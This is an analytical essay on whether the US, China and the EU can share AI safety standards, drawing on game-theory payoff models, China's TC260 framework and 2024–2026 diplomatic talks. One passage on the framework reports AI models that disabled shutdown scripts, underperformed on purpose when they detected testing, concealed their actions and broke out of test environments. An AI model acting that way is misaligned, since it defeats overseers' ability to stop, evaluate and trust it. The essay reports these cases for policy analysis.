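The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the researchers proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures", namely model registration, disclosure and tripwires.

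Registration lets a government know which advanced models exist on its territory, and disclosure gives it information about them. A tripwire is a warning sign, chosen in advance, that triggers a response. The group's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. The red lines, which the group drew in Beijing earlier that year, rule out systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

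The three measures in the minimal set mainly give governments information and time. The statement's other proposals are much more demanding. Above a threshold, a developer would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that its design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. This is close to licensing, which the American executive order of June 2026 explicitly does not authorise.

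The signatories were scientists speaking for themselves. Their agreement shows that informed people in both countries can fear the same things, which is useful evidence against the idea that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI. It is weaker evidence of what their governments would give up.

### What rivals can work on together

Two governments that fear the same danger may still not want to work on it together. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on AI safety research. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

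Safety and capability are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. To learn how much harm a model could do, evaluators need techniques that draw out its best performance. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their products.

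Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research against these risks. They consider verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used for training, without revealing much else. Protocols are mostly a written record of what both sides already know. One example in the paper is a common definition of an "AI incident", which would make national reporting systems compatible.

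Evaluation is therefore one of the harder areas, although GCSP calls the duty to test before release the strongest point of agreement. The two judgments are compatible because states can pursue a common goal separately, which Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, without doing the work jointly, which they call collaboration. China and the United States can each require tests for cyberattack skills without sharing the tests, but neither will then know whether the other's tests are any good.

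The idea that safety work can benefit competitors has wide support among researchers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) used the phrase "areas of mutual interest" and gave the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It proposed agreed risk thresholds, shared incident reporting, and hardware that could let a state prove it is keeping a promise without exposing proprietary information.

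Casper and colleagues describe the document as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". Its contributors include people from public bodies in China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU, but nobody listed under a US federal agency. An engineer at Huawei and one at OpenAI can agree that a problem deserves research while their governments refuse to regulate it in the same way.

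### A model of two states

Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a possible global public good. People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can stop them from using it. If China prevents the release of a model that could help someone design a pandemic pathogen, people in Brazil are safer too, whether or not Brazil contributed anything. Brazil, or any other state, may therefore prefer to let others contribute.

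A simple model shows when this is a problem. Two states each decide whether to adopt a safety rule. A state gains *b* from its own adoption and *s* from the other's, and loses *c* by adopting. If both adopt, each gets *b* + *s* − *c*. If only one adopts, it gets *b* − *c* and the other gets *s*. If neither adopts, both get zero.

Let *b* = 3 and *s* = 4. The table gives the result for one of the states at three different costs.

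| | *c* = 2 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Only this state adopts | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Only the other state adopts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If adopting the standard costs 2, each state adopts it whether or not the other does. Adopting raises a state's payoff from 0 to 1 if the other holds out and from 4 to 5 if the other adopts, so they need no treaty.

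At a cost of 5, both states prefer joint adoption, which gives each of them 2, to no adoption, which gives them 0. But a state can get 4 by holding out if the other adopts, and it loses 2 by adopting if the other holds out. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each has an incentive to hold out, and both may end up with nothing.

When *c* is 8, a treaty that both states kept would leave each of them at −1, so they are right to refuse it. In general, a state adopts the rule alone when *c* is less than *b*. When *c* is between *b* and *b* + *s*, the rule is worthwhile for a state only if the other adopts it too. When *c* is above *b* + *s*, the rule is not worthwhile for either state. These results hold whatever a state's reasons for valuing the benefits, which is what the common-danger view requires.

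### Making a promise last

States can sometimes escape the dilemma at *c* = 5 if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each stops complying for good when it catches the other cheating. Complying is worth 2 a year. Cheating is worth 4 a year until the other state finds out, and nothing after that. If discovery takes one year, complying is the better choice for a state that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes four years, the state has to value them at least 84% as much. Verification therefore helps even if no state is caught, because a state that expects quick discovery has less to gain from cheating.

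But a government that expects to win the AI race outright within two years may not care much about the years after, so the repeated game gives it little reason to comply.

Other countries can also change the payoffs by closing their markets. IDAIS suggested making market access conditional on global standards, and demand-side governance would work similarly. At *c* = 5, a state will adopt on its own if it would lose more than 2 in trade by staying out. The same method would work at *c* = 8 with a penalty above 5, but both states would then be worse off than with no rule. Importing countries might still welcome the rule.

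### Where real standards fall

Reporting serious incidents to a domestic authority is probably a rule that states can adopt with little sacrifice, because the burden falls on a few large companies and the government learns about dangers on its own territory. Protecting model weights from theft is another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes limiting the spread of potentially catastrophic weights to rogue actors and tracking AI chips to prevent smuggling, and a state that does these things protects itself as well as others.

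The burden of testing before release depends on how long it can delay a product. The 30 days in the American scheme suggest that the administration finds a delay of about a month tolerable, at least while developers can decline to take part. A rule that held a model back until its developer had proved it safe would be much more burdensome and would probably create a dilemma.

Sharing incident reports with a rival is also a dilemma, even though it seems to require little of the sender, because each state mainly wants the other's warnings. The sender's benefit from its own report, *b*, is close to zero, so even a small loss from sharing it outweighs the benefit.

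Limits on open-weight models have a similar structure. Much of the benefit of holding weights back goes to other countries, while the state that imposes the limit gives up users and influence. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and call managing their misuse a shared international interest. The interest is shared, but with these incentives it may not be enough to get states to impose limits.

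The drawbacks of jointly testing models' cyberattack skills could well outweigh the benefits, since testing may require each side to reveal how its infrastructure works. A halt to frontier development is the most disputed case. A government that expects a decisive advantage from AI and thinks disaster unlikely will put the cost of a halt at 8 or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

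In a model from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whether two developers both benefit from working safely depends on the risk of disaster. Each developer chooses between safe and unsafe work in each round. If both work safely, each earns 1 per round, and if neither does, each earns 2, so joint safety leaves both worse off if no disaster occurs. But unsafe work increases the risk of disaster over the race. Two developers who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the maximum risk. Safety is better for both once *p* is above 9/68, or about 13%. Officials who disagree about whether the real risk is 5% or 20% would therefore disagree about whether joint safety benefits both sides.

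### What the sorting assumes

The model assumes that both states face the same benefits and costs, but those of the United States and China differ, and India's differ even more. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although companies pay most of the cost of these rules and lobby accordingly. It also assumes that a state always benefits when its rival's AI is safer. A government may not think so if safer AI sells better or makes the rival's army more effective.

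The most important assumption is that the benefits add up. With some dangers they don't, because a model released in either country can harm both, so one state's precautions are nearly useless unless the other takes them too. Blomquist and colleagues call this a weakest-link problem. Suppose each state gains 7 only if both adopt, and adopting lowers a state's payoff by 5. Joint adoption is still worth 2 to each, but a state that holds out while the other adopts now gets nothing, so it has no incentive to cheat. A state that adopts alone loses 5, so it should adopt if it thinks the chance of the other adopting is above 5/7, or about 71%.

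Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the main obstacle to shared safety practices is each side's doubt that the other will adopt them, and reassurance could achieve more than punishment.

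### When a state fears losing its lead

Critics of the common-danger view can accept the model but dispute its numbers. Donald Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period", as Greminger reports. A president who believes this will count every week of delay as a military loss. If a rule costs 2 in staff and paperwork, he might raise that figure to 5 or 8 to account for the lost lead.

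*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this argument. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". A state that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure if its rival continues. If safety work slows progress, both states cut it to the minimum they can get away with, and the world ends up with less safety than would be best for all.

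This is a serious argument, but a state loses ground only if its rival does not slow down as well. Suppose a state gains 3 from adopting a rule and 4 from its rival adopting it, while adoption brings a direct loss of 2 and a lead is worth 3. A state that adopts alone gets 3 − 2 − 3 = −2, so it will no longer act by itself. A state that holds out while the other adopts gets 4 + 3 = 7. If both adopt, neither gains a lead and each gets 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, the same as if leads did not matter. Fear of falling behind therefore turns a rule that each state would adopt alone into a dilemma, but both states still benefit from adopting it together.

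The formula for security gives a similar result. If both states slow by the same amount *d*, each one's security falls by (1 − ψ)*d*, which is zero when ψ is 1. A state that fears losing its lead may still have reason to reject a joint rule if a third country keeps racing, if the delay hurts one side more, or if one side continues in secret. Equal delays also preserve the current ranking, which the state in second place may resent. The race experiment's main finding, given in its title, is that falling behind drives unsafe development, so the weaker competitor may be harder to persuade.

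### Safeguards that pay for themselves

Defenders of the view have a better reply for some rules than for others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that dropping safety requirements makes a country more secure, a claim it finds in a speech by US Vice President JD Vance and a submission by Google. It argues that AI enables new cyberattacks and misinformation in the short run, and that in the long run there may be systems nobody fully controls. A country that races ahead without safeguards is exposed to harm from its own models as well as its rival's.

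Security for model weights is the clearest example. A thief who copies an American model for a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese model for an American one, wipes out part of a lead that cost billions of dollars. The more a government fears its rival, the more it gains from preventing theft, so fear raises *b*. Incident reporting is another good example because it barely slows development, and the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies only to safety work that slows development. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. The major AI powers could be such a group for weight security and incident reporting. They are much less likely to be one for a rule that keeps a finished model off the market.

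States that would each adopt a rule on their own may still choose different rules. One may require a report within 24 hours and another within two weeks, or one may require reports of escapes from a test environment while the other does not. *GT-HarmBench* groups standard-setting with games in which all players prefer a common choice but may disagree about which one. This kind of dispute is easier to settle than a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by breaking the standard once the others use it. But states still compete over whose definition is adopted, and Bucknall and colleagues note that both states and companies have used international standards bodies to advance their own interests.

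## The view that political foundations change what safety means

Suppose the United States, China and the EU all enact the sentence "No developer shall release an unsafe model." A Chinese regulator could use it to block a chatbot that accurately describes the 1989 killings in Beijing. A European regulator could use it against a model that marks down job applicants with foreign names, and an American regulator could use it against a model that helps hackers break into a power station's computers. All three would be enforcing the same text, but one might allow a model that another prohibited.

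The third view holds that a state's foundation determines what the state wants to protect, so governments with different foundations disagree about what a definition of safety is for, and a common text hides the disagreement until someone has to apply it. In the standard-setting games described earlier, governments agree on the definition's purpose and compete over whose definition to use. An analysis in the South Korean news outlet OhmyNews applies the third view to the US-China talks of September 2026, arguing that Americans fear technology that escapes human beings, while the Chinese government fears technology that escapes the order of state and society.

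### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents, such as a model misbehaving) from security (protection from enemies, such as a thief copying the model). Mandarin has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for both.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose how to put it into English. China's main guidance on AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its Chinese title page uses *anquan* where the English has "safety", and also within the word for "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) translated the title of the previous edition with "security". Translators used both English words for a single *anquan* in a set of Chinese industry commitments, reproduced in ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025).

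The vocabulary alone proves little, since German *Sicherheit* also means both safety and security, and German officials can still distinguish product defects from espionage. The official doctrine attached to the Chinese word *anquan* matters more. TC260 begins its principles with a formula from Chinese diplomacy, a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of *anquan*. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (Liu and Xu, 2025) presents those four adjectives as the basis of China's whole approach to governing AI risk. An official who starts from "comprehensive" security has no obvious reason to address hostile rumours and the loss of control over an AI model in separate documents.

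### Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it is not in itself breaking the law. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described it as a set of recommendations.

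China can quickly turn guidance into standards, though. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared version 2.0 with the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expected binding standards to follow much faster in China. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

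The text directly addresses loss of control. The drafters write in the preface that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and they call for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. One of the five governing principles is headed in English "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Under it, the drafters call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. This wording closely follows a speech that Xi Jinping gave in July, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes in English, so the concern has backing well above the level of a standards committee.

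The drafters also warn that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task. It may bypass protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. They add cases from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after an order to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
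- Some broke out of their test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside.

According to the passage, such behaviour casts doubt on whether safety evaluations work. A Western laboratory could include this passage in its own safety framework almost unchanged.

It could not do that with some of the other entries. OhmyNews lists several that have no equivalent in American documents, including illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, and "cognitive warfare", a term for hostile attempts to shape what a population believes. In another entry, the drafters write that "individual countries" maliciously use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which threatens supplies of chips, software, tools and services. They class this as an inherent risk of AI, in the same chapter as invented answers and deceptive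 models. OhmyNews also reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

Listing export controls as a safety risk makes some sense if *anquan* covers everything that could make a system fail. A hospital that relies on an AI service is in trouble whether a bug or a foreign government cuts it off. But only the foreign government can lift its controls, whereas engineers can fix a bug. Accepting export controls as a safety risk therefore also means accepting a complaint about American trade policy.

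Political content also appears in the technical entries. In an injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in a model's input. According to TC260, the model then bypasses its guardrails and outputs "illegal information", and an entry on bad training data ends with the same phrase. In China, illegal information includes political speech that is lawful elsewhere. Engineers in Hangzhou and Paris could therefore share a method for resisting injection attacks but disagree about which outputs it should prevent.

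The table shows how the framework has changed, drawing on Reuters, Sheehan and Singer, and OhmyNews.

| Version | Main subjects or additions | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Risks in the technology and in its use | A future possibility: AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Open-weight models, effects on jobs, knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a scheme for grading risks | A sudden "leap" in intelligence could come first; a new governing principle and "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
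| 3.0, September 2026 | AI agents and robots as separate categories, regulatory sandboxes | Reported behaviour of existing models, and signs of self-improvement |

In two years the drafters went from describing a scenario they could not rule out to reporting behaviour they say has already happened. They also kept the political entries. Sheehan and Singer noted the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content in version 2.0, alongside the new material on catastrophe.

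### Safety in Brussels and Washington

The EU also has a broad concept of safety. Article 1 of its AI Act lists among the law's purposes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act defines "systemic risk" to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that discriminated against millions of people could therefore pose a systemic risk without physically injuring anyone.

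American officials have been moving away from the word "safety". President Biden's 2023 order called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the title of Trump's June 2026 order as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". By September the administration was talking about "super intelligence".

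The change of vocabulary narrowed the subject but did not eliminate it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's risk framework. Cyberattacks, weapons and runaway systems stayed on the agenda, and OhmyNews describes the risks that Congress is debating as mainly a matter of how powerful a model is. American usage is therefore now narrower than Chinese or European usage, and most of what it covers is included in both. This overlap helps anyone looking for a common core, but security officials also tend to define a threat by who poses it. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, endangered China's critical infrastructure.

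Outside the core, the definitions can contradict each other. The same Action Plan directed the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points. An article in The Strategist, an Australian security-policy site, urges democratic governments to set global standards that ban undisclosed political censorship in AI. A model may avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown because Chinese regulators require it to, and that avoidance would make it fail the American evaluation. No wording can satisfy both requirements, so a shared standard has to leave the subject out.

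### Whether the catastrophic core can stand alone

The third view rules out common standards only if the shared dangers cannot be separated from the rest of what each state means by safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, thinks the disagreement is narrower. He told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. He was speaking of experts rather than governments. His organisation also works on this kind of cooperation, so he has some interest in the answer.

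The framework partly supports him. TC260 calls for research into "consensus guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks without requiring ideological agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors included staff of Chinese and American companies, has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control. But Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote, according to China Daily, that version 2.0 of the framework protects a bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. He seems to treat these as parts of one goal.

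A workable test is whether officials can establish that the harmful event happened without first deciding which opinions are lawful. The theft of a model's weights, an attack on an electricity grid, and detailed help with making a pathogen all pass easily.

Loss of control means mostly the same thing across political systems, but it needs a careful definition. Sheehan and Singer describe the Chinese fear that AI will escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". TC260 lists refusing users' instructions alongside deceiving evaluators, yet developers everywhere train models to refuse some requests. If a model declines to identify protesters for the police, a European may think the safeguard worked, while an official in Beijing may think the system disobeyed. A definition based on observable, unauthorised acts, such as a model copying itself to another computer, would exclude refusals.

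Differences of priority are harder to resolve through drafting, and Tse's phrase understates them. According to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave loss of control over highly advanced AI a "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises six AI risks listed by Chen Yixin. His list puts threats to political and ideological security first and foreign technology controls fourth, and has no heading for loss of control. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation its "first priority".

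A state's priorities affect how it enforces a law more than what the law says. China could enact the same testing duty as the EU and then assign most of its evaluators to test for forbidden speech. Its capacity for other tests is already limited. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A state can give such tests higher priority after an incident, but an incident would not resolve a contradiction over censorship.

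### Values or free-riding

There is some evidence that states can separate technical from ethical questions. In *Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence Standard Setting*, Nora von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) found that technical experts from rival states, including the United States and China, readily worked together on technical AI standards in transnational standards bodies, but governments were much less willing to agree on ethical standards in international organisations. She attributed the difference to the participants, the issue and the type of strategic game involved, though her evidence was preliminary.

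Why states agree more easily on technical standards than on ethical ones is open to dispute. One explanation is that their values differ. Engineers can agree on a data format because, unlike a fairness standard, it doesn't involve liberty or public order. The other explanation is free-riding, which can prevent agreement even between governments with identical values. States are tempted to free-ride when they would have to restrain their own industries on ethical grounds, but companies that gain from using a common format have no such temptation.

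If values are the obstacle, like-minded states should agree easily on ethical standards, even burdensome ones. If free-riding is the obstacle, states with opposed values should still sign ethical texts that impose no burden. Democracies and one-party states both adopted UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, which fits the free-riding explanation, but this is weak evidence because vague wording also lets governments with different values sign. Engineers worked on the technical standards and governments on the ethical ones, so the choice of participants may also account for some of the difference between the two.

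For the minimal set, the answer matters most where a duty is expensive, such as keeping a dangerous model off the market. That duty involves few contested values. If von Ingersleben-Seip's pattern is mainly about free-riding, limiting standards to the catastrophic core will mostly remove disagreement over values, which is the smaller obstacle, but leave free-riding.

### Large-scale manipulation

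Manipulation of public opinion is the hardest of the four risks in *The Essential Convergence* to separate from politics. All three powers have a version of this concern. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the company has a "critical capability level", a threshold for extra precautions, covering models that could change beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes settings. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, opposes using AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other states' internal affairs and social systems.

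Negotiators might propose that developers must test how well their models can persuade people and withhold any model capable of harmful manipulation. States could agree on the test fairly easily. Researchers could recruit several thousand people, have half of them discuss a policy with the model and the other half discuss something unrelated, and compare the two groups' opinions of the policy a week later. Laboratories in Hangzhou and London could run the same experiment and agree on how much the model had changed people's views.

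States with different political foundations would disagree about which kinds of persuasion are harmful. Imagine that a model uses accurate figures to persuade a million Chinese readers that local officials understated the deaths in a flood. Chen's article accuses hostile forces of using AI to spread political rumours and incite antagonism, and an official could easily apply that description here. Most Europeans would consider it ordinary political speech. Imagine instead that a government uses a model to post thousands of approving comments under invented names for its own citizens to read. This is close to what European regulators mean by manipulation, but the clause in the Chinese initiative concerns interference in other countries. An American administration that wants "misinformation" out of its risk framework may not trust any government to decide which persuasion is harmful.

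Negotiators could try to define the event by method instead of message, for example as one operator running more than 10,000 accounts that pose as different people. Investigators can count accounts without judging opinions. But a government that runs such accounts will want an exemption for itself, which would exclude the case that worries Europeans most. Testing models for persuasion raises another problem, because a propaganda department could use the scores to choose its next model.

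States could therefore agree on only part of a standard for manipulation. They could share the experiment, and perhaps a duty to report large networks of fake accounts, but a ban on "harmful manipulation" would hide the disagreement that the third view predicts. Leaving out the ban would disappoint European negotiators, because the shared standard would then omit a risk that their own code classifies as systemic.

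### Linking the core to other demands

Negotiators may also refuse to separate issues that drafters can treat separately. A Chinese delegation whose experts class export controls as an inherent risk of AI can ask why the talks cover models that escape human control but not restrictions on chip exports. Suspicion of American motives adds to the pressure to link these issues. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, a *China Daily* editorial described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

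Beijing's conduct suggests that its position on export controls is more negotiable than its position on ideology. On 16 October 2026, about a month after TC260 published version 3.0, China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Most of the proposed rules concern parts of the AI industry (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Chinese officials evidently don't regard export controls as unsafe in themselves, though they could reply that they object only to coercive ones.

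A joint document can also record a complaint of this kind without turning it into a duty. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, with one co-lead in Beijing and the other in Cambridge. They criticised export controls in a passage on geopolitics and dealt with major global risks in a separate chapter. Governments could similarly put the complaint in a preamble and the reporting duty in an operative clause, if Washington would sign the preamble.

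## The view that rivalry and sovereignty rule out binding common standards

Even a rule that avoids every dispute over values has to be acceptable to competing governments. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails on AI, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

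Trump was giving a short version of the argument from rivalry. A second argument, from sovereignty, is that a country should not let outsiders write its laws. This argument would apply even among states that trusted each other completely.

### Why rivals might agree only to empty rules

The argument from rivalry starts from a government's fear of losing its lead. In the two-state model above, such a government could still gain from a joint delay, but it would need to be sure that its rival had slowed down too. Companies train models inside guarded data centres, and a government that wanted to cheat could order them to say nothing. Inspectors would provide some assurance, but they might also learn how the models work or what the army uses them for. A government could therefore reject a burdensome rule because nobody can check compliance, and then reject inspections because they would reveal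 too much.

On this view, rival states agree only to rules that require what they already intended to do, or to rules so vague or hard to check that signing them changes nothing. If this is right, even a long list of agreements between rivals is no evidence that they can restrain each other.

Sceptics can make the argument too hard to disprove, because once governments have signed an agreement, it is nearly always possible to say that it demanded little of them. A fairer test is whether the agreement obliged either government to do something it would not have done otherwise, and whether the other government could find out if it broke its word. An agreement that met both conditions would count heavily against the argument.

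### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on AI chips.

Six months later in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). According to Dawn, an official Chinese summary echoed the point, so both governments put it on record.

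The statement does badly on both questions. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither government can inspect the other's command software. The statement also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that a president receives. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and wants Britain, France and Russia to join, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Such rules might require a military to change its practices. The 2024 statement probably didn't, though officials in either country can cite it against a general who wants to automate more.

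The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. Four days after Trump left Beijing that May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed to start a new dialogue. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on television that its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Keeping models from such groups puts neither government at a disadvantage to the other, so this sort of aim is consistent with the rivalry argument.

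Treasury Secretary Bessent also suggested that the United States was in a position to discuss guardrails because China was "substantially behind", whereas Trump had given competition as a reason to avoid them. If Bessent meant what he said, the talks could become harder as China catches up.

At the September summit in Washington, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the agreement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

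Warning a rival can hurt the sender's interests, but if nobody has defined an incident, a government that stays silent has not broken the agreement. The agreement therefore fails on the second question for now, although a definition could change that. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

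Bessent was more forthcoming in the same article, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Pre-release testing is part of the minimal set, so this exchange would bring the talks closer to the content of a shared standard. But it would not commit either country to a test, and Bessent warned in the same speech that the two governments' approaches would not always converge.

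### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Much of the coverage relied on one American official's description of the meeting to report an agreement. The table separates the accounts, using a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), Xinhua's account in Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), and reporting by CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*) and VOA.

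| Account | Content |
|---|---|
| Bessent, on CNBC the next day | Humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, and no "major military operation" should start without a person involved |
| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Trump, in public | To APEC leaders: opposition to "globalist regulation". To Fox News: he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together |
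| Written statements | A Chinese readout, but no American one in the first days; no published text with the military commitment |

Bessent gave two different versions of the commitment. One requires humans to take part in any military decision, which would bar a drone from choosing its own target. Under the other, humans must take part only in launching a major operation, so a commander could approve an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, raises the same issue and adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

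The understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, while one official described the understanding in a 2026 interview. That week, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint written declaration promising dialogue on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Standard's editorial *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

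Bessent may have reported a sincere oral understanding, or he may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something firmer. The public record fits both. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If so, a real human-control rule would require China to give up some of that speed, and if the rivalry argument is right, Beijing would be slow to put such a rule in writing.

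### Chip restrictions in the same week

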